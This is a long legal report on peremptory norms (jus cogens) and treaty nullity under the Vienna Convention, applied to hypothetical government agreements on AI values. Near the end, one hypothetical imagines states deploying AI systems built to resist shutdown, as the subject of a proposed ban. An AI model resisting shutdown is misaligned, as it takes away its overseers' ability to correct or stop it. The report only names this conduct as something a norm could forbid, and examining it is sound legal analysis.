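# Peremptory norms and the limits on what states can agree about AI values

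## State consent and the rules it cannot set aside

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens* (Latin for "compelling law"), is a rule of international law that binds every state, including states that never agreed to it, and that no treaty can set aside. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture are familiar examples. Such rules are exceptional because most international law depends in some way on states' agreement, and states that have agreed to a rule can usually agree to drop it.

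The modern definition of a peremptory norm dates from 1969 and is in Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Governments have since begun to negotiate about artificial intelligence, and some of these negotiations concern values, meaning what AI systems must do, refuse, promote or obey. In this report, an "AI-values agreement" is any agreement between governments on these matters, binding or not. Whether peremptory norms limit what such an agreement may contain depends on how states make law.

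### How states make law

There is no world legislature to make international law. Lawyers take their list of its sources from the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court. The three main sources are treaties, custom and general principles of law.

Treaties are the clearest example of states being bound by consent. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a pact, a protocol or an exchange of letters can qualify. A state becomes a party by consenting, often through signature followed by ratification. It must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A treaty places no obligations on other states unless they consent.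 A conference can adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds majority, but the text does not bind any state, however it voted, until that state separately agrees to be bound.

Custom is a general practice that states accept as law, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. The immunity of diplomats from arrest developed this way, long before states wrote it into a convention. Custom requires less explicit consent than a treaty because states sign nothing, and a state that stays silent while a rule forms is bound by it. A state can avoid this only as a persistent objector, by opposing the rule openly and consistently while it forms. A treaty rule may also become custom and so bind states that never joined the treaty. General principles, the third source, are those that national legal systems share, such as the finality of a court's judgment between the parties, and they mostly fill gaps left by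 treaties and custom.

Sovereign equality is the usual explanation for why consent matters so much. If no state has authority over another, a state can come under a duty only by accepting it. This explanation fits customary law less well than treaties, but it does show why states may normally agree to undo rules they made by agreement.

States also adopt many texts that do not bind them, known as soft law. These include recommendations, declarations and most UN General Assembly resolutions. Soft law can still have indirect legal effects, because it records what governments think the law is or ought to be. When the ICJ held in 2012 that the ban on torture is peremptory, it cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a 1975 General Assembly resolution alongside treaties and national statutes.

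The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) is the fullest modern statement on peremptory norms. It contains 23 conclusions with commentaries from the UN expert body that drafts statements of international law. The conclusions are soft law, so they are not binding in themselves, but they are strong evidence of the law. Governments received them warily. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), a resolution adopted without a vote, welcomed the end of the Commission's work but only "took note" of the conclusions. The United Kingdom told the Assembly's legal committee that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice". Mexico's delegate, according to the United Nations summary of the debate, complained that the committee had never seen "such a watered-down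 resolution".

### Article 53, clause by clause

Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. The article defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that the "international community of States as a whole" has "accepted and recognized" as allowing no derogation and as modifiable only by a later norm "having the same character". The drafters offered this definition only for the convention, but courts and governments now use it well beyond the law of treaties.

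A peremptory norm must belong to *general international law*, which means it must have equal force for all states. A rule that only European states share cannot qualify, however much they value it, and governments that commented on the International Law Commission's work agreed almost unanimously on this. Most peremptory norms begin as custom. The Commission accepted that one might also be based on a treaty provision or a general principle, but acknowledged that there is little practice to support this.

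A claim can fail on this first requirement alone. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a US federal appeals court considered whether a peremptory norm forbids the death penalty. It counted 61 countries, about 32 percent, that had abolished the penalty completely. The court reasoned that abolition was not a customary rule and so could not be a peremptory one.

The phrase *accepted and recognized* adds a second requirement. States must accept the rule as law and also accept that no group of them may agree to set it aside. For example, nearly every state accepts that diplomats are immune from arrest, but two states could agree to give up that immunity between themselves, and nobody would call their treaty void. The Commission therefore asks for evidence of this second kind of acceptance, and evidence that the rule is important is not enough. The evidence may come from official statements, legislation,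 national judgments, treaties or UN resolutions.

Grammatically, Article 53 can also be read so that "accepted and recognized" describes "general international law" and requires only ordinary acceptance. The Commission rejected this reading because a rule of general international law already has general acceptance, so the phrase would add nothing. That seems right, and the rejected reading would also leave no test for deciding which general rules are peremptory.

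The Commission takes *the international community of States as a whole* to mean "a very large and representative majority" of states, spread across regions, legal systems and cultures, rather than every state. It also warns against simply counting states. No single government can veto a peremptory norm or exempt itself by persistently objecting. Only the views of states count. Canada had suggested giving weight to international and non-governmental organizations, but the Commission kept them to a supporting role. On that approach, an AI company's published principles or a petition by scientists could only supply context. Governments added the phrase about the community of states at the conference that produced the convention; it was not in the Commission's 1966 draft.

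The last clause allows only a new norm of the same rank to replace or alter a peremptory norm, and establishing the new norm presumably takes the same very large majority. It is less clear how such a change could start, since any treaty that anticipated it would be void.

Italy once told the General Assembly's legal committee that this definition was tautological. The criticism is understandable, because the definition identifies peremptory norms by the fact that states treat them as peremptory. It gives no reason for that treatment and lists no norms. The Commission added that these norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community", but declined to make that part of the test.

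### Two meanings of derogation

Lawyers use "derogation" for two quite different things, and only one of them is at issue in Article 53.

The first is contracting out, in which some states agree among themselves not to apply a rule to one another. This is normally allowed. Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, two or more parties to a multilateral treaty may modify it between themselves if the treaty does not forbid the change, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. States cannot contract out of peremptory norms. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the British delegate spoke of a need for rules of a higher order than those "from which States could contract out".

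The second is emergency suspension, which belongs to human-rights treaties. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a state facing a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation may temporarily suspend certain rights without another state's agreement, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Lawyers call the rights that the Covenant exempts from suspension "non-derogable", but a non-derogable right in this sense need not be a peremptory norm. The ban on torture is both. The Covenant's ban on imprisoning people merely because they cannot perform a contract is also exempt from suspension, but it is not on the Commission's list of peremptory norms. Self-determination is on that list, but the Covenant does not exempt it from suspension.

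### The eight norms on the Commission's list

The annex to the 2022 conclusions lists eight peremptory norms, given here with an example of conduct that would breach each. The Vienna Convention has no such list.

- The prohibition of aggression: a state sends its army to annex a neighbour's province.
- The prohibition of genocide: a government sets out to destroy an ethnic group by killing its members.
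- The prohibition of crimes against humanity: security forces murder civilians as part of a systematic campaign against a political movement.
- The basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war: a commander orders the shelling of a residential district in order to kill the civilians who live there.
- The prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid: a statute reserves the vote and the best land for one race.
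- The prohibition of slavery: an owner buys, sells and works people as property.
- The prohibition of torture: police give a suspect electric shocks until he confesses.
- The right of self-determination, a people's right to decide its political status and pursue its own development: a colonial power keeps a territory against the will of its people.

The list has less authority than it appears to have. The International Law Commission compiled it from its own earlier work and said that it had not applied its new test for peremptory norms to the eight entries. It also didn't define their scope, so it is unclear how much "the basic rules" of humanitarian law cover. The order of the entries implies no ranking. The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission had previously described other rules as peremptory, including the ban on piracy and, in 1976, the ban on massive pollution of the atmosphere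 or the seas. Privacy and freedom of expression, which come up often in debates about AI, are not on the list.

### Obligations owed to everyone

Peremptory norms are closely related to obligations *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all"), which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Every other state therefore has a legal interest in seeing them kept. If a state breaks an ordinary trade treaty, only its treaty partners may complain. If it commits genocide, any state may invoke its responsibility, even one that has suffered no harm, and courts have begun to hear such claims. Every peremptory norm creates obligations *erga omnes*, but not every such obligation comes from a peremptory norm. Duties to protect the environment of the high seas, for instance, are owed to all but are not necessarily peremptory. Peremptory status determines whether states may agree to set a rule aside,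 while *erga omnes* status determines who may object when a state breaks it.

### Validity and legitimacy

An agreement is valid if it has legal force, and legitimate if it has a moral claim to be followed or supported. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a heavily indebted state signs an AI treaty because its main creditor has threatened to call in its loans. The treaty obliges it to use only AI systems that follow the creditor's official view of history. Its people had no say and would have refused. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but on the usual reading financial pressure is not force. There was no fraud, and nobody bribed or threatened the negotiator. Unless its content conflicts with a peremptory norm, the treaty is probably valid. Few people would think it deserved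 support. Those who object may well be right, but their objection concerns the treaty's legitimacy, and a court applying the law of treaties could not act on it.

### What governments might agree about AI

An agreement on AI values could be a treaty, like the Council of Europe's convention on AI. States would negotiate and ratify a text, and be answerable to one another for keeping it. The agreement could also be a recommendation, which the members of an international organization adopt as guidance, as UNESCO's members did for the ethics of AI in 2021. Or it could be a political declaration, which leaders sign at a summit without meaning to create any legal duty. A document's title does not determine its type, so a "declaration" whose signatories meant to bind themselves under international law would be a treaty.

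The effect of a peremptory norm on an agreement depends on the agreement's form. Suppose a clause required AI systems to help any party's interrogators torture prisoners. A treaty containing that clause would be void. If an international organization put the clause into a decision that would otherwise bind its members, the International Law Commission's view is that the decision would create no obligation to the extent that it conflicted with the ban on torture. A recommendation or political declaration creates no legal obligation to invalidate, so its text would stand. A government that acted on it would still break the ban, and the fact that other states had also signed would be no defence.

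Torture is an easy case, because hardly any government claims a right to it. Governments disagree far more about what AI systems should be allowed to say about religion, how far they should obey the state, and whose values they should promote. In law, whether there is content that no AI-values agreement could authorize, whatever its form and however many governments accepted it, depends on what the peremptory norms cover and why they bind. An agreement that passed every legal test might still fall below a human-rights floor, a minimum that no agreement may breach whatever its parties accept. Whether such a floor exists is a question about legitimacy as well as law.

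## How a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm becomes void

A treaty may conflict with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, or a treaty that was lawful at first may come into conflict with a norm that emerges later. The Vienna Convention imposes much harsher consequences on a treaty that conflicted from the start.

### Treaties in conflict from the beginning

Such a treaty never has any legal force. Under Article 53 the whole treaty is void, not just the offending clause. Article 44(5), in the text published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, rules out any "separation of the provisions". If governments put a clause on AI-assisted torture into a treaty with fifty harmless clauses on safety testing, all fifty would be void too.

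The Convention is more flexible about defects such as fraud. If one state deceives another into a treaty, the deceived state may challenge the whole treaty or, on certain conditions, only the clauses that the fraud affected. It may lose that right if it accepts the treaty after learning the facts. Neither rule applies to a conflict with a peremptory norm, so later acceptance cannot make such a treaty valid. The difference makes sense because the rules on fraud protect the deceived state, which may decide to keep the treaty, whereas a treaty to enslave people harms those who had no part in making it.

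Total nullity also has limited effects, because the parties can conclude the treaty again without the conflicting clause, and under Article 43 they remain bound by any duty they would have had without the treaty.

States sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision as it applies to them. A reservation cannot release a state from a peremptory norm either. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty on the right to education. That right is not a peremptory norm, so a state could make a reservation to it without conflicting with one. But a reservation that denied schooling to one racial group might well violate the peremptory ban on racial discrimination.

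### Treaties overtaken by a new norm

Under Article 64, a treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm "becomes void and terminates". It was valid until then, and what the parties did under it remains valid. They only have to stop performing it. The treaty terminates when states as a whole accept the norm as peremptory, a moment that may be very hard to date.

Here part of the treaty can survive if it meets all three conditions in Article 44(3); otherwise the whole treaty ends. The parties must be able to apply the rest of the treaty without the offending clauses. Those clauses must not have been an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty as a whole. And continuing to perform the rest must not be unjust, a condition the Commission takes to cover effects on outsiders as well as the balance between the parties.

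The nearest thing to a judicial example is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Aloeboetoe et al. Case*, a 1993 judgment on compensation for the killing of seven Saramaka men in Suriname. The Saramaka are descended from Africans who escaped slavery under the Dutch. The court had to decide who the victims' heirs were, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, wanted it to apply Saramaka custom. The Commission relied partly on a 1762 treaty with the Netherlands that let the Saramaka govern themselves. But the treaty also required them to capture runaway slaves and return them to the governor, who paid 10 to 50 florins for each, and it allowed them to sell their other prisoners to the Dutch as slaves.

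The court said it did not need to decide whether the agreement was a treaty. Even if it was, it "would today be null and void" because it contradicted a peremptory norm that had emerged after the agreement was made.

This is limited authority because the finding was hypothetical and did not affect the result. The court applied Saramaka custom anyway, reasoning that Surinamese family law had no practical effect among the Saramaka. It also did not ask whether the clauses on self-government could survive without the clauses on slavery. The self-government clauses might have failed the condition about consent, since the return of runaways was plausibly one of the main things the Dutch wanted. But the court should have addressed the question, because without severance, a rule against slavery deprived the descendants of escaped slaves of a treaty that protected their autonomy.

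### Undoing what the parties did

States may act on a void treaty before anyone establishes that it is void. Article 71 therefore places two duties on the parties to a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm from the beginning. They must eliminate, as far as possible, the consequences of anything they did in reliance on the conflicting provisions, and they must bring their relations into line with the norm. The words "as far as possible" make the first duty one of best efforts.

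A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void as a whole, but the parties have to undo only the effects of what they did under the conflicting provisions. Suppose two governments conclude a treaty to hand each other prisoners for interrogation under torture and to share weather data. The whole treaty is void. The governments must do what they can for the prisoners, such as releasing and returning them, but Article 71 does not require them to delete the weather data.

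When a new peremptory norm voids an existing treaty, the parties generally do not have to undo what they did under it, because they acted lawfully at the time. Rights and situations that arose under the treaty continue unless keeping them would itself breach the new norm. In the Saramaka example, no one would have to repay a bounty paid in 1765, but the captive would have to be freed.

### Why a state cannot just declare a treaty void

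At the 1968 session of the Vienna conference, many governments supported the idea of peremptory norms but feared that states would use them to escape inconvenient treaties. The French delegate objected that the draft did not explain how to recognize such a norm and gave no court control over "such a new and imprecise notion". Norway's delegate also worried about disputes that nobody could settle. The conference responded to these concerns with the procedure now in Articles 65 and 66.

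A state that thinks a treaty is void must notify the other parties of its claim in writing and say what it proposes to do. They have at least three months to object, or less in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, the state may go ahead. If a party objects, the parties must look for a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find no solution within twelve months and the dispute concerns a peremptory norm, any party to the dispute may take it to the ICJ, unless they all agree on arbitration instead.

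These rules bind only parties to the Convention, and some of them have made reservations that exclude the ICJ's jurisdiction. In its 1997 judgment on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ suggested that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law. The Commission reads that remark as covering the duty to consult in good faith, but not the court's power to decide disputes.

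The International Law Commission's own conclusion 21 is therefore only a recommendation. It follows the same timetable and extends it to rules from other sources, such as custom. The main difference is that if the objecting state offers to submit the dispute to the ICJ or another body that can bind both sides, the state claiming nullity should wait for the decision. If nobody makes such an offer within twelve months, the procedure no longer prevents that state from acting, though its conduct may still turn out to be unlawful.

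A state must follow a procedure before it can disregard a treaty as void, even though a void treaty never had legal force, because the state's claim that the treaty is void may be wrong or dishonest. If each party could judge its own claim, any government could accuse a treaty of violating self-determination and stop performing it the same day. The Commission therefore insists that a party cannot excuse itself from performing a treaty just by declaring it void.

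A state does not have to torture people while it waits for a ruling, because the ban on torture binds it independently of the treaty, and in the Commission's view nothing excuses a breach of that ban. The procedure exists to stop a state from using one suspect clause as a pretext for abandoning all the others. A later section covers which states may bring a claim and before which court.

### What counts as a conflict

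Neither Article 53 nor the 2022 conclusions define "conflict". The Commission's commentary suggests that two rules conflict when states cannot apply both at once without one "infringing on, or impairing, the other". A treaty that requires genocide plainly meets this test. It is less clear whether a treaty that merely permits genocide does.

One could argue that two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. A permission would then never conflict with a prohibition, because the state can decline to use it. On this view, a treaty in which two governments allowed each other to torture their exiled dissidents would be valid, because neither government would have to torture anyone.

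A treaty that only permits torture, without requiring it, must still conflict with the ban, because its only point is to release the parties from the ban in their dealings with each other. Peremptory norms by definition do not allow states to contract out in this way. The word "impairing" also seems to cover such a treaty, as nobody could give effect to a permission to torture without weakening the ban. The Saramaka judgment offers some support. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights mentioned both the duty to return runaways and the permission to sell prisoners when it explained why the treaty would be void, but it did not consider whether the permission would have been enough by itself.

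Clauses that are neutral on their face are harder to judge. A promise of military assistance, for example, could cover both repelling an invader and installing a puppet government. The Soviet Union had a treaty with Afghanistan when it sent in its army in December 1979. That month the US State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, wrote that if the treaty did "lend itself to support of Soviet intervention" of that kind, it would be void because it conflicted with the ban on the use of force.

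Owen's test is very broad, since a government could use many ordinary defence treaties to support an unlawful war. It seems better to treat the treaty as valid but not as authorizing the invasion. The Soviet Union is then no better off than if the treaty were void, and states do not lose treaties merely because an unscrupulous government could abuse them.

A rule does not conflict with a peremptory norm merely because it makes the norm harder to enforce. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, the ICJ found no conflict between peremptory norms and the rule that one state's courts may not hear civil claims against another state. This immunity does not permit anyone to harm people, though it may leave victims without a remedy.

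### Reading a treaty so that no conflict arises

Conclusion 20 makes this preference for a lawful reading a general rule. Where a treaty appears to conflict with a peremptory norm, courts and governments should, as far as possible, interpret and apply the treaty consistently with the norm. The rule builds on Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

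The EU's Court of Justice did something close to this in 2016, when it ruled on a challenge by the Front Polisario, Western Sahara's independence movement, to a trade agreement between the EU and Morocco. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, and the agreement did not specify whether it applied there. The court reasoned that the agreement had to respect self-determination and so could not have included the territory, which left the agreement in force with a narrower scope.

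Under consistent interpretation, a court may only give words a meaning that the normal methods of interpretation support. It could not, for example, read a clause requiring torture as a clause about ordinary questioning. Sometimes the wording is compatible with the norm and only a particular use of it would cause a breach, in which case the state must apply the treaty differently. A treaty is void only if neither method can resolve the conflict. The Commission expects few such treaties, having said in 2001 that interpretation would resolve "all or most apparent conflicts".

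### Is Article 53 a dead letter?

There is very little practice to test that expectation against. Apart from the Saramaka judgment, the main judicial example is *Prosecutor v. Taylor* (2004), in which the Special Court for Sierra Leone was trying Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia. The court's statute recognized no immunity for officials. The judges had to decide whether that provision was valid, and they applied it because it did not conflict with any peremptory norm. The Commission reasonably infers that they would have refused to apply it if it had, but the case did not require them to do so.

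Governments have occasionally claimed that a particular treaty conflicted with a peremptory norm. In 1963 the Dutch delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee that the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave Germany the Sudetenland, was one of the few treaties that had come to be seen as contrary to "international public order". But Germany obtained it by threatening war, so it is at least as good an example of coercion, which Article 52 now covers separately.

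In the Timor Gap Treaty of 1989, Australia and Indonesia set up a zone of cooperation in the sea between northern Australia and East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. When Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia at the ICJ, Australia stated in its written defence that the treaty would be invalid if it conflicted with the right of self-determination. Australia did not concede that there was a conflict, but it accepted the principle even though its own treaty was at stake. Like Owen's memorandum on Afghanistan, though, the statement was conditional, and neither shows a government treating a treaty as void.

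The legal scholar Daniel Costelloe has written that one may fairly ask whether the Convention's provisions are "now virtually a dead letter". Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and judge, wondered whether Article 53 had been "an outright flop". The Commission replies that states accept the rule and do not generally conclude treaties that conflict with peremptory norms.

Disuse does not show that a rule has lost its force. Few governments would publish a treaty to commit genocide even if no rule forbade it, and a government that wants to torture prisoners can do so without a treaty. But this also weakens the Commission's reply, since the absence of such treaties may have little to do with Article 53. Lusted (2020), in *Treaties, Peremptory Norms and International Courts*, reports that Cassese himself came to think the rule had "perhaps" deterred some agreements, but rightly answers that this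 is very hard to prove.

She argues more broadly that courts have taken the "practical bite" out of peremptory norms. The main evidence is *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted, by nine votes to eight, that British courts could grant Kuwait immunity from a torture claim. The ruling is a serious setback for anyone who expects peremptory norms to override every other rule, but it has much less bearing on Article 53 because nobody was asking the court to annul a treaty. Governments accept the rule on nullity in principle, but no court has yet had to rely on it to strike down a treaty in force.

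### Binding decisions of international organizations

States can also create obligations through organizations they belong to. A UN Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter binds every member, and the EU binds its members through regulations and directives. Peremptory norms limit these acts too, but under the Commission's conclusion 16 an act fails to create an obligation only "if and to the extent" that the obligation conflicts with such a norm.

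A treaty is entirely void if even one of its clauses conflicts with a peremptory norm from the beginning, whereas the same clause in an international organization's binding decision fails alone, provided the other clauses can stand without it. Governments that want to protect the rest of an AI agreement from one doubtful provision would therefore do better, on this point at least, to adopt the agreement through an organization with power to bind them.

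Governments disagree about whether peremptory norms limit the duty to obey the Security Council. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other treaty obligations, and some governments doubt that peremptory norms are an exception. The United Kingdom told the General Assembly's legal committee that no state practice supported a right to disobey the Council because of a conflict with a peremptory norm. Russia warned that recognizing such an exception could undermine the Council's work. But Qatar argued that Article 103 does not extend to peremptory norms, and Switzerland's highest court held in the *Nada* case that the duty to carry out Council resolutions ends where they conflict with those norms.

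The Commission sided with the second group, reasoning that Article 103 cannot apply to a decision that creates no obligation. That is logical, but it assumes that peremptory norms outrank the Charter, which is part of what the objectors question. The Commission also tried to reassure them by saying that an open conflict was highly unlikely. It told states to try a consistent interpretation first and then follow the procedure in conclusion 21, so that no state could ignore a resolution just because it disliked it.

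### Why there is little to annul in soft law

As the Commission uses the term, a conflict is between two rules of law. A recommendation or political declaration contains no rules of law, so Article 53 does not apply to it. The first step in assessing any agreement on AI values is therefore to establish whether it is legally binding.

The Commission is now working on this question. *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* (Santalova, 2026) describes five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026. None of them mentions peremptory norms. Under these conclusions, whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended, and a statement in the agreement that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to identify that intention. "Normally" allows for cases in which other provisions, such as a clause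 on settling disputes, suggest the opposite.

Documents that mix binding and non-binding provisions are harder to classify. Santalova reports that the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an agreement against piracy, is non-binding by its own terms except for one provision on mutual assistance. The Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, Mathias Forteau, earlier thought that a binding provision automatically makes such an agreement a treaty, but he has since agreed to deal with these exceptional cases in the commentary. If his earlier view is right, one binding clause in an AI declaration would be enough for Article 53 to apply.

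Peremptory norms also limit the indirect legal effects of soft law, such as its use in interpreting treaties or its contribution to new custom. An interpretation that conflicted with such a norm would be contrary to conclusion 20. If many governments endorsed a forbidden practice in a declaration and then carried it out, they would gain no customary right to do so unless states as a whole accepted a new peremptory norm.

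## The view that peremptory norms rest on acceptance by states

A peremptory norm can void a treaty between two willing governments. On one view, it has this authority because states as a whole have accepted that none of them may contract out of it. The main rival view holds that these norms bind because of what they protect.

### The case for acceptance

On this view, Article 53 is a limit that states place on their own agreements. They negotiated it, they decide which norms fall under it, and they can replace a norm if enough of them accept a new one. Similarly, a parliament that requires a special majority to amend certain laws makes those laws harder to change but keeps control of them.

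The practical argument is that acceptance leaves evidence. A legal adviser who wants to know whether a draft treaty would be void can look up votes, statutes, judgments and official statements. There is no comparable record of which values are fundamental, and if fundamental values were the test, governments could drop treaties they had come to find immoral. Some members of the International Law Commission thought along these lines. Dire Tladi, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, records in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms* that Mathias Forteau opposed any mention of "fundamental values" because the Vienna Convention does not mention them and adding them would be a "legal innovation". The Commission included the phrase but kept acceptance by states as the test.

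Weak states arguably have the most to gain from an acceptance test. Once states as a whole have accepted a norm as peremptory, a treaty that violates it is invalid even if a great power pressures a small state into signing. Tladi told the General Assembly's legal committee that peremptory norms are "the weapon of the weak and the disenfranchised". The test also limits the moral claims of strong states. In the nineteenth century European powers justified colonial rule partly by claiming to represent civilization, and a strong state can usually find a moral reason to override a weak one. Under an acceptance test, such a claim has no legal effect unless governments from every region share it. Rich democracies could not make their own view of free speech peremptory, however sincerely they held it.

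Nearly all governments accept the method of identifying peremptory norms by what states have accepted. Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, reports that only Armenia opposed it in the 2022 debate, arguing that "the moral law is the foundation for their historical recognition". Even the United States and Israel, the project's biggest critics, accepted the basic framework. This agreement is good evidence of how lawyers should identify a peremptory norm, but much weaker evidence of why one binds. A government may believe that torture is wrong whatever states think, and still want lawyers to use acceptance by states to prove that the ban on torture is peremptory.

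### How states made the rule

The history of Article 53 gives the acceptance view some support. At the Vienna conference of 1968–69, the Soviet bloc and many newly independent states pushed for the article, which some of them saw as protection against treaties that colonial powers had imposed. France led the opposition. Several other Western governments accepted the principle but feared that states would abuse it.

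The conference also added the requirement of acceptance. Finland, Greece and Spain proposed that the international community must have "recognized" the norm. The drafting committee added "accepted" because the ICJ's Statute uses "recognized" for treaties and general principles and "accepted" for custom. According to the International Law Commission, the committee's chair, Mustafa Kamil Yasseen, told delegates that "as a whole" did not mean every state and that "a very large majority" would be enough. Lawyers now use this threshold, which comes from his explanation and does not appear in the text itself.

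Delegates adopted the article in 1969 by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions, but they still had to settle who would decide whether a norm qualified. Many Western governments wanted the ICJ to decide, while the Soviet bloc rejected compulsory jurisdiction. Near the end of the conference, a group of African and Asian states proposed a compromise in which disputes about peremptory norms could go to the ICJ and most other disputes about a treaty's validity would go to conciliation, which produces only recommendations. The compromise passed by 61 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The conference then adopted the whole Convention by 79 votes to 1 (France), with 19 abstentions.

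So states wrote this limit themselves and bargained over its safeguards. But nobody concluded from France's vote that France was still free to make a treaty allowing slavery.

### What the two steps demand

The Commission's conclusions 4 to 8 treat the two requirements of Article 53 as separate steps, first establishing the general rule and then its peremptory rank. The same document can be evidence at both steps, but it has to show something different at each. A UN resolution that condemns a practice suggests that states think the practice is unlawful. It is evidence of peremptory rank only if the text, or what governments said when they voted, shows that no agreement could make the practice lawful. The Commission adds that a resolution's weight depends on the votes, abstentions and explanations given, and a treaty's weight depends partly on its reservations and the number of ratifications.

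Courts have been less careful. In 2012, the ICJ cited evidence on torture that included national laws and regular denunciations. This evidence shows that states forbid torture, but it hardly shows whether two states could agree to allow it. It is plausible that no government that denounces torture everywhere can think a treaty could permit it, but only because torture is so grave, and the acceptance view was meant to work without judgments of that kind.

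The Commission says that a simple majority of states is too few for the "very large and representative majority" that the second step requires, but it gives no number. Among the UN's 193 members, the threshold could be two thirds (129) or nine tenths (174). Since the majority must also be representative, twenty objecting states scattered around the world might matter less than twenty that make up most of one region.

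A fixed number of states would be arbitrary, and states do not vote on individual norms. But leaving the threshold vague takes away some of the predictability that is the acceptance view's main attraction. The Commission has no good answer to the question the Holy See Mission asked in *UNGA 77*, a statement to the General Assembly: "who is to define what a 'very large' majority of States is?"

### Why objecting does not exempt a state

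A persistent objector is exempt from a rule only while the rule remains ordinary custom. If states as a whole later accept the rule as peremptory, the exemption ends under conclusion 14(3), even if the state still objects. The Commission reasons that peremptory norms apply to every state and outrank other rules, including the one that protects persistent objectors.

The standard example is apartheid South Africa. Its governments defended racial segregation for decades as an internal matter, and at the ICJ in the 1960s they denied that any general rule against racial discrimination existed. Other states did not accept that these objections exempted South Africa. The General Assembly repeatedly condemned apartheid, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo. But the example proves less than lawyers sometimes suppose, because South Africa belonged to the UN, whose Charter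 commits members to promote human rights without distinction as to race. Its critics therefore did not need a peremptory norm, and the ICJ relied on the Charter when it condemned apartheid in Namibia in 1971.

*Domingues v. United States* deals with the point more directly. A Nevada court sentenced Michael Domingues to death in 1993 for crimes he had committed at 16. In *Report Nº 62/02* (2002), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that the sentence violated a peremptory norm against executing people for crimes they committed as children. It relied partly on changes in national legislation and found that acceptance of the norm crossed "political and ideological boundaries". The United States replied that the evidence the Commission had considered did not establish any such prohibition, customary or peremptory. The Commission answered an argument based on persistent objection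 by saying that peremptory norms bind "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence".

The finding is clear but has limited authority, because the Inter-American Commission can only make recommendations to the United States. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ended executions for crimes committed under the age of 18, but it based its decision on the US Constitution. Neither example shows an objecting state giving way because a norm was peremptory. Government statements are better evidence for conclusion 14(3). Chile, Iran, Mexico and South Africa, among others, have told the legal committee that the persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms.

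The Commission adds in its commentary that if several states object persistently, a customary rule may still form, but their objections may show that states as a whole do not accept it as peremptory. The United Kingdom stressed this in 2022, according to the United Nations summary of the debate. An objection therefore cannot exempt a state from a peremptory norm, but it may help prevent a norm from becoming peremptory.

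Tladi argues that critics of an established peremptory norm would need a very large and representative majority of their own to demote it, and that "even ten States" would fall short. The same ten states might have blocked the norm if they had objected while it was forming.

### An AI norm that the leading AI states oppose

Suppose 180 governments accept that no state may deploy AI systems built to resist shutdown, and that no treaty may allow it. Five governments object from the start, and companies in those five countries build nearly all of the most capable systems.

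The five states' best argument is at the first step. Custom requires general practice, and the ICJ said in 1969 that this should include the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. If only five states can build such systems, the restraint of the other 180 is weak evidence, because they could not build them anyway. The majority could point to a widely ratified treaty and steady protests against the five, but a court might reasonably find that no customary rule had formed.

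If the rule did pass the first step, it could become peremptory over the objections of the five, because they are less than 3 percent of the UN's members and the Commission's test gives no extra weight to technological power. The norm would then bind them, and a treaty among the five to permit such systems would be void.

If the five persuaded thirty allies to object with them, the rule might remain ordinary custom instead of becoming peremptory. It would then not bind the persistent objectors, and the other states could set it aside among themselves by treaty. Leading AI states thus have good reason to object early and to recruit others. But the five would also need most of the world to agree before they could make their own AI values peremptory for everyone, and this requirement is the best protection the acceptance view gives weaker states.

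### Does a majority's acceptance amount to consent?

One objection is that a state that rejects a norm has not consented to it just because other states have accepted it. If sovereign states take on duties only by agreeing to them, the number of other states that have agreed should not matter. Tladi himself describes the creation of obligations without states' consent as "nothing short of revolutionary".

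Taking part in the international legal order is not real consent to its rule for making higher norms, though defenders of the acceptance view sometimes reply that every state has consented in this way. States have no way of refusing this consent, since they cannot realistically leave the order. Former colonies found it already in place, and France voted against the rule.

It seems better to give up the claim about consent and keep the claim about acceptance. Peremptory norms would then come from states collectively, without each state having to agree. Ordinary custom already works somewhat like this, since it binds new states that had no part in making it. The revised view still relies on evidence and still protects against the morality of a single bloc. But it needs a reason why a very large majority may bind the rest. That reason can't be that states have accepted majority rule, because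 a dissenter may not have accepted that either. The natural answer is that some acts are too terrible for any state to claim an exemption, but that is the rival view. Acceptance therefore explains well how to identify a peremptory norm, but only partly why the norm binds a state that rejects it.

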